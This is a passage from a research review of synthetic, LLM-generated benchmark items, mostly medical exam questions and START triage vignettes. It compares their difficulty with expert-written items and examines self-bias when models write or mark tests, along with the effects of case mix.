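| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions than on the human-written ones, and their ranking didn't change. On the generated CondaQA bundles, three models scored higher, Qwen did slightly worse, and Llama dropped from first place to last. Someone using the generated bundles to choose a model for its grasp of negation would therefore reject the one that did best on the human-written bundles.

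Llama's 15-point fall could be due to chance, since there were only 44 generated bundles and the fall is about 1.4 standard errors. Gill and colleagues call Llama the only exception to the pattern of higher scores on generated data. But Qwen and GPT-4 Turbo also did slightly worse on some of the generated CondaQA edits, and Llama did better on single CondaQA questions (81.4% compared with 81.0%).

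For the DROP comparison, Gill and colleagues used the human-written questions that already had suitable edits, and these questions turned out to be unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the regular DROP test, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. The generated questions are clearly easier than the selected ones, but for GPT-4o they may be about as hard as DROP in general.

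The reviewers' judgements of validity did not reveal the difference in difficulty. Gill and colleagues think the reviewers liked the generated edits because the edits were simple and followed the guidelines closely. Simple edits are probably easier for models too.

### Medical exams that people sat

The largest gap comes from a practice exam in neurophysiology at the University of Bonn. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues, 2026), 145 second-year medical students answered 20 questions written by ChatGPT-4o and 20 written by a faculty member, on the same 20 topics. They got 77% of the ChatGPT questions right and 48% of the faculty questions. The two sets separated stronger from weaker students about equally well, with discrimination values of 0.29 for the ChatGPT questions and 0.30 for the faculty questions. Because one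 lecturer wrote all the faculty questions, part of the 29-point gap may reflect how hard that person makes exams.

Laupichler and colleagues also used the Bonn exam to test whether labels affected how students rated the questions. They split the questions into two blocks of 20 and told the students that a lecturer had written the first block and ChatGPT the second. Each block actually contained ten questions from each source. After every question, the students rated its wording and its relevance to their upcoming exam on a seven-point scale.

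Students rated the wording of questions labelled as ChatGPT's lower, whoever had written them, and the odds of a higher rating were 43% lower with that label. Actual authorship made no significant difference to the wording ratings, but students rated the questions ChatGPT had written as more relevant than the lecturer's under either label. Laupichler and colleagues suggest that students may have preferred questions they could answer. The effects were small, with all average ratings between 5.4 and 6.0. All students also seem to have seen the block labelled as ChatGPT's second, so tiredness or the particular questions in that block could explain some of the label's effect.

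Law and colleagues compared 100 questions written by ChatGPT-4o with 100 written by a panel of 26 experts, for an exam that doctors in Hong Kong must pass to start emergency medicine training. The same 24 doctors took the ChatGPT questions as a mock exam and the experts' questions as the real exam three weeks later. They got 78% of the ChatGPT questions right and 69% of the experts', and the extra study time before the real exam may have narrowed the gap. The average discrimination, a measure of how well a question separates stronger from weaker candidates, was 0.22 for the ChatGPT questions and 0.26 for the experts', which is not a significant difference.

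The doctors' scores on the two Hong Kong exams had a correlation of only 0.45, so the exams did not rank them very similarly. Measurement error explains only part of this. With the reliabilities that Law and colleagues report, 0.75 and 0.83, two tests of exactly the same ability should correlate at about √(0.75 × 0.83), or 0.79. The lower correlation suggests that the exams tested partly different things, although with 24 doctors the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.72. Two tests can therefore discriminate equally well on average and still rank people differently.

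A paediatrics exam gave the clearest sign that AI-written questions are worse at discriminating between stronger and weaker students. *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* (Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli, 2026) tested 159 Australian medical students on 25 questions by Microsoft Copilot and 25 by a paediatrician. Discrimination averaged 0.19 for Copilot's questions and 0.29 for the paediatrician's, a significant difference, and three of Copilot's questions had negative discrimination. The students answered 66% of Copilot's questions correctly and 59% of the paediatrician's, but this difference was not significant.

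Two studies found no significant difference in either measure. In *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions* (2025), Ahmed, Kerr and O'Malley gave 142 students at St Andrews practice exams containing a total of 50 GPT-4 questions and 50 human-written ones. In *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* (2026), Hölzing, Meynhardt and colleagues trained a GPT model on lecture slides, past exam questions and other local material, then used 15 of its questions in a regular exam in Würzburg.

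The most demanding setting was a Swiss national specialty exam in gynaecology and obstetrics. Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions*, started with 90 questions drafted by GPT-4o. Screening, revision and a blinded review board cut these to 23, and 12 went into the exam. The 304 candidates got 85% of those 12 right, compared with 74% of 14 new expert-written questions and 69% of 89 older ones from the question bank.

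| Exam | Items, synthetic and expert-written | Synthetic items answered correctly | Expert-written items answered correctly | Discrimination, synthetic and expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn | 20 and 20 | 77% | 48% | 0.29 and 0.30 |
| Hong Kong | 100 and 100 | 78% | 69% | 0.22 and 0.26 |
| Australia | 25 and 25 | 66% | 59% | 0.19 and 0.29 |
| St Andrews | 50 and 50 | 70% | 64% | 0.24 and 0.28 |
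| Würzburg | 15 and 14 | 79% | 81% | 0.08 and 0.09 |
| Switzerland, junior candidates' discrimination | 12 and 14 (new) | 85% | 74% | 0.24 and 0.19 |

(The Bonn and Swiss discrimination figures are correlations and the others are values of D, so they are comparable only within a row.)

The synthetic questions were easier in five of the six exams, usually by 6 to 11 points. The differences at St Andrews and Würzburg were not significant, but their 95% intervals (about −3 to 15 points and about −16 to 12 points) both include a gap of 9 points, as found in Hong Kong. Both sets of questions in Würzburg were also too easy to separate stronger from weaker students well. On six of the 15 synthetic questions and nine of the 14 faculty questions, more than 90% of the students answered correctly.

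In their significance test for difficulty in the Swiss exam, Anschuetz and colleagues treated the candidates as the sample. The result therefore shows that similar candidates would also find these 12 questions easy, but not that they would find another 12 from the same process easy.

Model-written questions are not always easier for people. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026), a study of data science courses, cites evidence that students sometimes score lower on model-written questions even when experts have reviewed those questions favourably.

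### Easy for people is not the same as easy for models

These exams show how hard the questions were for students and doctors, but a benchmark has to be hard for models. Difficulty for people and for models can differ greatly. On the CondaQA development set, people pass 82% of the full bundles, while o3-mini passes 46% and Llama-3.3-70B passes 49%.

Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, measured how well language models can predict which exam questions people find hard, using 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 528 from the exam for physician assistants. Some models compared pairs of questions by difficulty, and others answered the questions themselves. The best predictions combined these signals with basic features of the questions, and their rank correlation with actual difficulty was 0.45 for the first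 exam and 0.49 for the second. Direct difficulty ratings by Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, did about equally well. Adding the models' own answers to the comparisons improved the predictions only slightly, so people don't necessarily find a question hard because a model gets it wrong.

Length may be one reason for the difference. *KNIGHT* (2026), which describes a system for generating questions, cites two studies in which language models did worse on longer medical exam questions. But *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) finds that length does not consistently explain how difficult a question is for people. Difficulty depends more on how the facts in the question relate to the correct and incorrect answers. A symptom makes a question easier if it rules out the incorrect answers, and harder if it also fits one of them.

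Length could explain part of the gap in CondaQA, where the human-written questions average 27 words and the generated ones 18, but it can't explain the gap in Syn-STARTS, where the synthetic narratives average 25 words and the expert-written ones 24.

### Why are synthetic cases easier?

One possible reason is that generators describe textbook patients. Reviewers in Hong Kong classified 84 of the 100 ChatGPT questions as tests of memory or basic understanding, compared with 56 of the experts' questions. The rest required the doctors to apply or analyse what they knew. In Switzerland, Anschuetz and colleagues found that GPT-4o kept returning to the same familiar topics when prompts were broad. In Bonn, the lecturer's questions tended to combine several topics, whereas ChatGPT's kept to one.

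This evidence is only observational, but the eating disorder study by McCalla and colleagues comes close to an experiment. Models diagnosed anorexia far less often when the researchers made the textbook presentations ambiguous. But the ambiguous vignettes had no certain answer, so the drop can't be attributed simply to greater difficulty.

Generators may also state the deciding facts too plainly. The Syn-STARTS prompt requires each narrative to summarise the vital signs that justify the colour. One synthetic patient has a head injury, is "confused and disoriented", and has a breathing rate of 38. Anyone who knows the START limit can triage this patient from the breathing rate alone. The TRIAGE case of the man with the neck wound adds that blood is dripping everywhere and that bandages hide whether it is pulsing, neither of which START uses. But that case also gives his capillary refill time,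 and many other expert-written cases state the vital signs just as plainly. The explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by adding the missing vital signs to the TRIAGE cases, removing the irrelevant details, and checking whether the models' scores rise to match those on the synthetic cases.

Van Elburg and colleagues saw higher scores on synthetic questions with every scoring method they used, and suggest that synthetic benchmarks may understate how hard a task is. They also note that their generation method was simple and did not include questions that require several facts or are designed to mislead.

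Filtering out ambiguous cases is a third possible cause, because those cases are often the hard ones. Suppose a fifth of the cases in a draft set are ambiguous, and a model scores 0.40 on those and 0.85 on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.76, and removing the ambiguous cases raises it to 0.85.

Several of these studies filtered their synthetic items in ways that could have this effect. Gill and colleagues required annotators to agree on the answers to generated questions, but took the human-written ones from the published sets. At St Andrews, reviewers rejected 31% of the 220 drafts, some because they went beyond what the students had learned and others because they were too simple. Anschuetz and colleagues acknowledge that their review may have removed the more complex questions. In Hong Kong, reviewers found ambiguous or unclear information in the first drafts of 15 of the experts' questions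 and only 3 of ChatGPT's, before any filtering. If unclear writing accounts for some of the difficulty of expert-written questions, a synthetic set would be better without that difficulty.

The last explanation is that the wrong options, known as distractors, are often weak in model-written questions, which makes the right answer easier to pick out. Examiners usually count a distractor as working if at least 5% of test-takers choose it. By that standard, 47% of the distractors in Copilot's paediatric questions failed, compared with 35% of the paediatrician's. Among the specialist candidates in Switzerland, 6 of 11 synthetic questions had no working distractor, compared with 2 of 11 new expert-written ones.

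If none of four distractors attracts 5% of candidates, more than 80% must have chosen the correct answer. It is hard to tell whether they did so because the distractors were implausible or because they knew the answer.

### The Glianorex test

To remove the effect of medical knowledge, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, used a fictional organ. A physician invented the organ, the Glianorex, with its own hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the description into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote multiple-choice questions about it, 488 in total, which they also translated into French. The researchers then tested models and two physicians who had not seen the textbooks. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

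The physicians each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions. The models averaged 64%. Since the models couldn't have learned about the organ either, they must have used clues in the questions and options, or general knowledge of how real diseases work.

Griot and colleagues then removed the questions and gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, only the four options. It still chose correctly 46.5% of the time, compared with 70% when given the full questions, so it kept about half of its advantage over guessing. The options it chose weren't significantly longer or shorter than the ones it rejected, so it probably wasn't relying on length. Its written reasoning sometimes included claims that very specific answers are usually right in exams, or that one option looked more like a typical exam answer than the others.

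This shows that model-written options can contain clues that models use and physicians miss. It doesn't show that they contain more clues than expert-written options, because there were no expert-written questions about the Glianorex. The Hong Kong reviewers provide a little evidence that they do. They found logical clues in six ChatGPT questions and words shared by the question and the correct answer in another six, but neither fault in the experts' questions.

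This explanation can't account for the gap in Syn-STARTS, though it may matter in multiple-choice exams. Every triage case has the same four colours as options, so the options give no clues about a particular patient.

### Asking for harder cases

There is little evidence that telling the generator to write harder questions works reliably. Anschuetz and colleagues refined their prompt over several rounds to get questions that test advanced skills. They still rejected 27 of the 90 drafts for being too simple, and the 12 questions that reached the exam were easier than the experts' questions.

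Models are also poor judges of whether the problems they write are hard. *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025) asked GPT-4o to write 385 hard programming problems and then rate their difficulty. GPT-4o rated 384 of them as medium. But it also rated most real hard problems as easy, so its ratings are weak evidence of how hard its own problems were.

Newer generators may do better. *CHIMERA* (2026) compared maths and physics problems written by GPT-5 and by Gemini 3 Pro with problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts. Two other models ranked the synthetic problems higher on average for overall quality. But these were judgments of quality, and a well-written problem may still be easy. Having the same models solve all three sets would test difficulty directly.

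None of these studies measured how prompting for harder questions affects the correctness of the answers. Gill and colleagues suspect that the steps and filters that made their questions valid may also have made them easier. They expect that matching the difficulty of the human-written sets would take many more rounds of prompting, manual checking and testing on models.

Selecting synthetic cases for difficulty is likely to raise the share that have a wrong answer in the key. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 cases, 30 of which are wrongly keyed. A model matches the key on 92% of the 970 correctly keyed cases and on 10% of the wrongly keyed ones. If researchers keep only the cases on which the model and the key disagree, they are left with about 78 correctly keyed cases and 27 wrongly keyed ones, so the wrongly keyed share rises from 3% to 26%. With a stronger model that matches the key on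 98% of the correctly keyed cases, more than half of the selected cases would be wrongly keyed.

START partly avoids this problem, because a generator can make a case harder without changing the facts that determine its triage colour. A narrative could report nine breaths in 15 seconds instead of 36 a minute, or describe a gruesome wound on a patient whose vital signs make him yellow. The program could still calculate the answer from the list of vital signs, although someone would have to check that the narrative matched the list. The added difficulty might also be the wrong kind, since a model could fail because it can't multiply nine by four, which may have little to do with why models fail on expert-written cases.

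## Do synthetic cases favour the model that wrote them?

Self-bias is the extra score a model gains on a test it generated. Van Elburg and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o had this advantage in their retrieval study, but they used only one generator, so they could not tell whether GPT-4o was better or was favoured because it had written the questions. Distinguishing these explanations requires a comparison with questions the model didn't write.

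### A formula for self-bias

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, first divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test:

relative score = model's accuracy ÷ average accuracy of the reference models

They then compare two tests:

self-bias = relative score on the test that the model generated − relative score on a human-written test

Dividing by the group's average adjusts for one test being easier than the other. Suppose model A generates a synthetic set, and models A and B form the reference group. The table shows two possible results.

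| Test | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | Average | A's relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| Synthetic, first result | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 1.2 |
| Synthetic, second result | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 1.3 |

In the first result, A has no self-bias. It leads by 28 points on its own test because it is the better model and the test is easier for both models. In the second, the self-bias is 0.1. Based on ability alone, A would be expected to have an accuracy of 1.2 × 0.70, or 0.84, so writing the test raised its accuracy by 7 points.

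The formula can mislead when the synthetic set is very easy. If A scored 0.95 and B scored 0.90, A's relative score would fall to 1.03 and its self-bias would be −0.17, even though nothing had put A at a disadvantage. Synthetic sets are often easier than human-written ones, so the formula could hide a strong generator's advantage on its own cases.

Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each generate a maths test and a language-understanding test, then had all seven take every test. The average self-bias was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test with an average accuracy of 0.70, these would be about 7 and 4 percentage points, enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

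The figures for individual models are less reliable, because some models had probably seen the human-written questions in training. A statistical check flagged two of the seven models in maths and four in language understanding. Prior exposure raises a model's score on the human-written test, which makes its self-bias look too small and the other models' self-bias look too large. These errors cancel in the average, because the seven models were also the reference group, so their relative scores on any test average 1.

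### Wording, choice of questions and repeated mistakes

To separate the causes, Yuan and colleagues let the model supply one part of the test at a time:

| Part supplied by the model | Self-bias, maths | Self-bias, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

For the first row, each model reworded the human-written questions, and the original answers were kept. For the second, OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for a human, rewording and answering the questions each model had generated. For the third, each model answered the human-written questions, and its answers served as the answer key.

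The effects add up to more than the total self-bias, so they must overlap. The answer key has the largest effect because models tend to repeat their mistakes. Suppose a patient is yellow under START triage rules, but a model answers "red" 80% of the time and "yellow" 20% of the time. The model would match a correct key 20% of the time, but would match a key it wrote itself 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

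The answer-key effect may be smaller in real synthetic tests, where a model answers questions it chose and probably makes fewer mistakes. When Yuan and colleagues used the other generators' answers to correct the keys of generated tests, self-bias in maths fell only from 0.121 to 0.111. (The starting figure is higher than 0.103 because they averaged over many random choices of generators and reference models.) However, the correction was weak, raising the accuracy of the keys only from 0.877 to 0.892.

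### Models that write the test and mark it

Translation has no single correct answer, so someone has to judge each response. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 passages in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, in which models are less proficient. All three models translated every passage into English, and the model that wrote each passage marked its translations. The table gives each translator's average rank, where 1 is best.

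| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test, so someone choosing a translator would simply get whichever model had generated the benchmark.

Xu and colleagues measured self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests. A negative value means the model does better on its own test. They also separated writing the test from marking it. In one version, an independent scoring program marked the translations. In another, the models marked translations of passages that people had written.

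| Model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Marks the test only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Writes and marks | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, but only Claude's results look like two biases adding up. Writing and marking together produced more self-bias than writing alone for all three models, but for Gemini and GPT-4.1, marking alone produced more than both together. The passages were different, so the comparison isn't exact.

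Uniform writing seems to be part of the cause. Each model's passages resembled one another, even on different topics, more than they resembled the other models' passages. Gemini got stuck repeating the same words in 22% of its passages, and it was slightly better than the others at cleaning up that repetition in translation. Models may also avoid writing passages they would handle badly. When they had to write a reference translation along with each passage, the translations of those passages scored better, which suggests they chose text they could translate.

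Self-bias was much smaller, at most 0.15 in either direction, when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. In a separate test with chatbot prompts, the bias in English and Korean was near zero for Gemini and Claude. GPT-4.1's was about −0.2 in both languages, much the same as in Bemba, though Xu and colleagues describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero.

Larger models also seem to show the bias, at least in languages they write poorly. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites an earlier finding that smaller models do better on their own generated data and larger ones do not, but the three translators were among the strongest models of their time.

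### Could a Llama model gain on Syn-STARTS?

Hagiwara and colleagues chose Llama-3.1-70B as their generator "to ensure independence from the models under evaluation". The six evaluated models came from Mistral, Anthropic and OpenAI, so none of them answered cases it had written. The design also limits the other causes of favouritism. A program checks the triage colours against the START rules, so Llama's mistakes about those rules should not reach the answer key. No model marks the answers, and the cases are in English, where the effect of style is probably small.

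Llama's assumptions can still affect the scores when a case omits details. The key lists the 75-year-old woman freed from debris as yellow, although the text doesn't mention her circulation. A model that assumes her circulation is normal matches the key and gets the point, while a more cautious model that answers "red" loses it. Another Llama model might be more likely to make the same assumption, but nobody has tested this.

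A hospital that used the published cases to compare Llama with other models would therefore be testing Llama on cases that Llama wrote. Models from other developers can also be connected to Llama. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further. Other developers may train their models on text that Llama generated, which may pass on some of its tendencies, and a model's name doesn't always reveal this. Developers may also train on the Syn-STARTS cases, since the full data are public, and a model trained on them could have memorised the answers.

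Some evidence suggests that synthetic test data can favour models related to the one that generated it. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) compared search systems on queries written by people, by GPT-4 and by an older model called T5. Systems built on GPT models tended to do better when GPT-4 had written the queries or judged the results. But the study included only 18 GPT-4 queries, and its statistical model covered only the effect of GPT-4 as the judge. That effect was small, and significant on one of the two scoring measures. The bias also affected the systems' scores more than their ranking.

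A more direct test is to change the model that writes the questions. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial knowledge, used Qwen-Plus to generate its questions and then had Claude Opus 5.5 write 300 more from a sample of the same source texts. GPT-6-sol, which belongs to neither family, scored 0.890 on the matching Qwen questions and 0.843 on the Claude questions (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.010 to 0.103). The Qwen questions may be easier, so a Qwen model's higher score on them would show bias only if its gain were clearly larger than that of unrelated models.

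The Syn-STARTS scores show why this comparison is necessary. Measured relative to the six evaluated models, GPT-3.5's score is 0.20 higher on the synthetic cases than on TRIAGE, and Claude 3 Haiku's is 0.18 lower. Sampling error in TRIAGE explains part of these differences, but self-bias can't explain any of them, because neither model wrote any of the cases. If GPT-3.5 had written them, its gain of 0.20 would have looked like strong self-bias.

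### Evidence from medical tests

No study appears to measure self-bias by having different models write the same short clinical vignettes. Two benchmarks of other medical material included the model that wrote the material, or a version of it, among the models evaluated.

Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, built 1,268 fictional patients from medical exam questions and had the model Kimi 2.5 write parts of their records. A version of Kimi then ranked first of ten models at diagnosing the patients, scoring 0.73 to GPT 5.3's 0.70, although GPT 5.3 had the better average rank over all five tasks. Kimi's lead doesn't show that the cases favour it, because Kimi may simply be better at diagnosis. Park and colleagues also set the answer key before Kimi wrote its parts of the records, so mistakes in its writing could not change the key. But Kimi had earlier extracted the diagnoses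 and findings from the exam questions, which a program then matched to standard medical codes, and mistakes in the extraction could have reached the answer key.

Wei, Min and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen model to write the questions in *EpiQAL*, a benchmark based on epidemiology papers. That model ranked fourth, eighth and fifth of 14 models on the benchmark's three parts. It therefore had no overwhelming advantage, although it might have ranked lower on questions it hadn't written.

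Screening can also put a model at a disadvantage. For two parts of the benchmark, Wei and colleagues rewrote questions that were too easy for four models, and then included those models in the evaluation. A question that passes this screening is more likely to be one that these four models get wrong.

Syn-STARTS would be a good place for a proper test, because the lists of vital signs already exist. Llama and GPT could each write narratives for the same lists, and both could then triage all the patients. Suppose these were the results:

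| Evaluated model | Llama's narratives | GPT's narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| GPT | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Llama does 6 points better on its own narratives than on GPT's, while GPT does 2 points worse on its own than on Llama's. The average gain from authorship is (6 − 2) ÷ 2, or 2 points. The other 4 points of Llama's gain arise because its narratives are easier for both models. This calculation doesn't require expert-written cases, but it would miss any bias in the vital signs.

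### How much do the remedies help?

The simplest remedy is to generate the cases with a model that isn't being tested. Xu and colleagues had Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each write and mark a test for three weaker open models, and all three tests ranked those models in the same order. But those models were far apart in quality, so this doesn't show that an outside generator would rank similar models correctly.

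Pooling several generators has the largest measured effect on self-bias. Yuan and colleagues first had the generators share topic lists, reword one another's questions and help correct one another's answers. They then combined the resulting tests, either equally or with more weight on those that agreed best with the pool. The table shows the average self-bias at each stage.

| Version of the test | Maths | Language understanding | Common-sense reasoning |
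|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| One generator, with corrections | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| Corrections and equal pooling | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Corrections and weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The full method also raised the correlation with scores on the human-written maths test from 0.79 to 0.94, but required about 30% more generated text. Most of the reduction in self-bias came from pooling, largely because it diluted each model's advantage on its own questions. If a model writes a third of the questions, an advantage of 0.10 on those questions shrinks to about 0.03 overall. With equal pooling, the measured self-bias was 0.031 for three generators and 0.008 for seven. Weighting made almost no difference with three generators.

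Pooling cases from several models is fairest when every model being tested writes the same number of cases. If GPT, Claude and Gemini write the cases and a hospital also tests a Mistral model, the first three may each have a small advantage that Mistral lacks. The hospital could avoid this by comparing each pair of models only on cases that neither wrote.

More varied material helps less consistently. Xu and colleagues picked the 50 most varied and the 50 least varied of each model's 200 passages and had the independent program mark the translations. For Gemini, self-bias was −0.17 on the most varied passages and −0.24 on the least varied; for GPT-4.1, it was −0.20 and −0.30; and for Claude, 0.05 and −0.21. When the models marked the translations themselves, variety made no significant difference for GPT-4.1.

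Models also tend to favour their own answers when marking. Independent marking removes this separate source of bias, and it matters most for medical tests with open-ended answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked it (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight models favoured their own answers, with or without a list of marking criteria.

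Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of markers from several model families. Averaging the ranks from all eight models would cut the advantage to about 0.15 positions (1.22 ÷ 8). Leaving out each model's ranking of its own answers would remove this direct advantage, but models could still favour answers from related models. A triage test avoids the problem because a program can compare the colour in the answer with the colour in the key.

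## Range of cases and case mix

Variety of wording, coverage of clinical situations and match to the proportions seen in practice need separate checks, because a set of vignettes can do well on one and badly on another. A set of 100 triage cases could describe a twisted ankle in 100 different ways and still test only one clinical situation. Another set could include one patient for every route through the START rules, all described in nearly the same sentence. It would cover the rules well, but in proportions unlikely to occur in a real disaster.

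### Wording and coverage in Syn-STARTS

Hagiwara and colleagues measured variety by comparing the language of the synthetic cases with that of the adult cases in TRIAGE. The narratives are about equally long (25 words against 24), but a set of 54 synthetic cases contains only about 187 distinct words, compared with 310 in the 54 TRIAGE cases. The count varied little between the ten synthetic sets (standard deviation 14), so chance variation between sets can't explain the gap.

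The nine published synthetic cases illustrate the repetition. Three patients have "severe head trauma", and three others were crushed, pinned or trapped under debris.

A small vocabulary isn't necessarily a fault in a START test, because the rules use few facts. It matters more whether the cases cover all seven routes through the rules. Green, yellow and black have one route each. The other four lead to red: breathing that starts only once the airway is open, fast breathing, poor circulation and failure to follow a command. The pool has 500 red cases, but that total doesn't show how many test each rule. In the three red cases in print, one patient starts breathing after the airway is opened and two breathe too fast. None is red because of poor circulation or failure to follow a command. Hagiwara and colleagues don't report the split for the whole pool, although readers could count it from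 the published vital signs.

Generated medical questions are known to cover topics unevenly. Zouakia and colleagues cite a comparison of 13 models that wrote urology questions, in which every model overused some key concepts or left some out. Syn-STARTS also excludes developing incidents by design. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that its cases are static and unrelated to one another, whereas the patients in a real disaster come from a single incident that is still developing.

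### What a larger set can and cannot fix

Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients are common cases and 20% are unusual. A model gets 90% of the common cases and 60% of the unusual ones right, so its true accuracy is 84%. If the generator produces only common cases, the model scores about 90% on a set of 54, with a 95% interval of 82% to 98%, which still includes the true accuracy. With 2,000 cases, the interval narrows to 89% to 91% and no longer includes it, so the hospital could be nearly certain of an estimate that is too high.

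A large enough random sample of cases will almost certainly include unusual patients. If a kind of patient makes up 2% of all cases, a random set of 54 has a 34% chance of containing none (0.98 to the power of 54), while a random set of 2,000 will almost certainly contain at least one. Generating more synthetic cases will not fill the gap if the generator never describes that kind of patient.

Syn-STARTS measured only precision in its experiment with different set sizes. The table shows the standard deviation between sets, averaged over the six models, and compares this average with the usual formula for sampling error.

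| Cases per set | Observed standard deviation | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.087 | 0.113 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.087 |
| 56 | 0.045 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.039 |
| 200 | 0.023 | 0.028 |

By the formula, going from 12 to 200 cases should divide the spread by 4.1 (√(200/12)), and the observed spread fell by a factor of 3.8. The observed spread was smaller than predicted at every size, probably because the number of cases of each colour was fixed. For example, a model that gets every green and black case right and half of the yellow and red ones has an accuracy of 0.75. The standard deviation of its accuracy would be 0.125 in completely random sets of 12 cases, but 0.102 in sets with exactly three cases of each colour, because the mix of colours would no longer vary between sets.

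The spread would have shrunk as the sets grew, however narrow the pool was. The ten sets of 200 cases use up the whole pool of 2,000, so the experiment amounts to randomly splitting the pool into ten. If the pool had contained only 40 different cases, each copied 50 times, the sets would have become more alike with size in the same way. Hagiwara and colleagues are right that larger sets give more reproducible scores, but that reproducibility is not evidence that the pool covers a broad range of cases.

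A better test would be to generate a second pool with a different model or prompt and compare scores on the two pools. If the scores differed by much more than sampling error, at least one pool would be missing something or have some other fault.

### How the mix of colours changes the scores

Hagiwara and colleagues also compared sets that had the TRIAGE mix (18 green, 11 yellow, 22 red and 3 black) with sets that had 14 cases of each colour. All the cases came from the same pool.

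| Model | TRIAGE mix | Equal colours |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The paper reports significant drops for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It uses a test designed for paired values, but the two kinds of set don't seem to be paired. Comparing the averages gives the same result, since both drops are between three and five standard errors. The two models tie under the TRIAGE mix of colours, but GPT-4 leads by three points when the colours are equally represented.

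The size of the drop suggests that GPT-3.5 is weak on black cases, the dying patients. Changing from the TRIAGE mix to equal colours replaces about 24% of the set, removing green and red cases and adding yellow and black ones. About four fifths of the added cases are black. To lose 7 points from this change, GPT-3.5 must score about 29 points lower on the added cases than on the removed ones (0.07 ÷ 0.24). TRIAGE has only three dying patients among its 54 adult cases, so a weakness of this kind has little effect on the overall score.

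Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy on each colour:

accuracy = w(green) × a(green) + w(yellow) × a(yellow) + w(red) × a(red) + w(black) × a(black)

Here a is the model's accuracy on cases of one colour, w is that colour's share of the set, and the four shares add up to 1. Two invented models show how the shares can decide which model looks better:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
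| Green | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Yellow | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Red | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Black | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Overall, TRIAGE mix | 0.852 | 0.843 |
| Overall, equal colours | 0.825 | 0.850 |

X leads under the TRIAGE mix, but Y leads when the colours have equal shares. X is better on green and red cases but misses half the yellow ones. Replacing two of the 22 red cases in the TRIAGE mix with yellow ones would put Y ahead.

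Neither mix is well justified. The TRIAGE mix reflects what the writers of a training exercise chose to include, and using equal numbers of each colour is simply convenient. Hagiwara and colleagues conclude that evaluators should justify how well their benchmarks represent real patients, but they give no figures for the mix of colours in real disasters.

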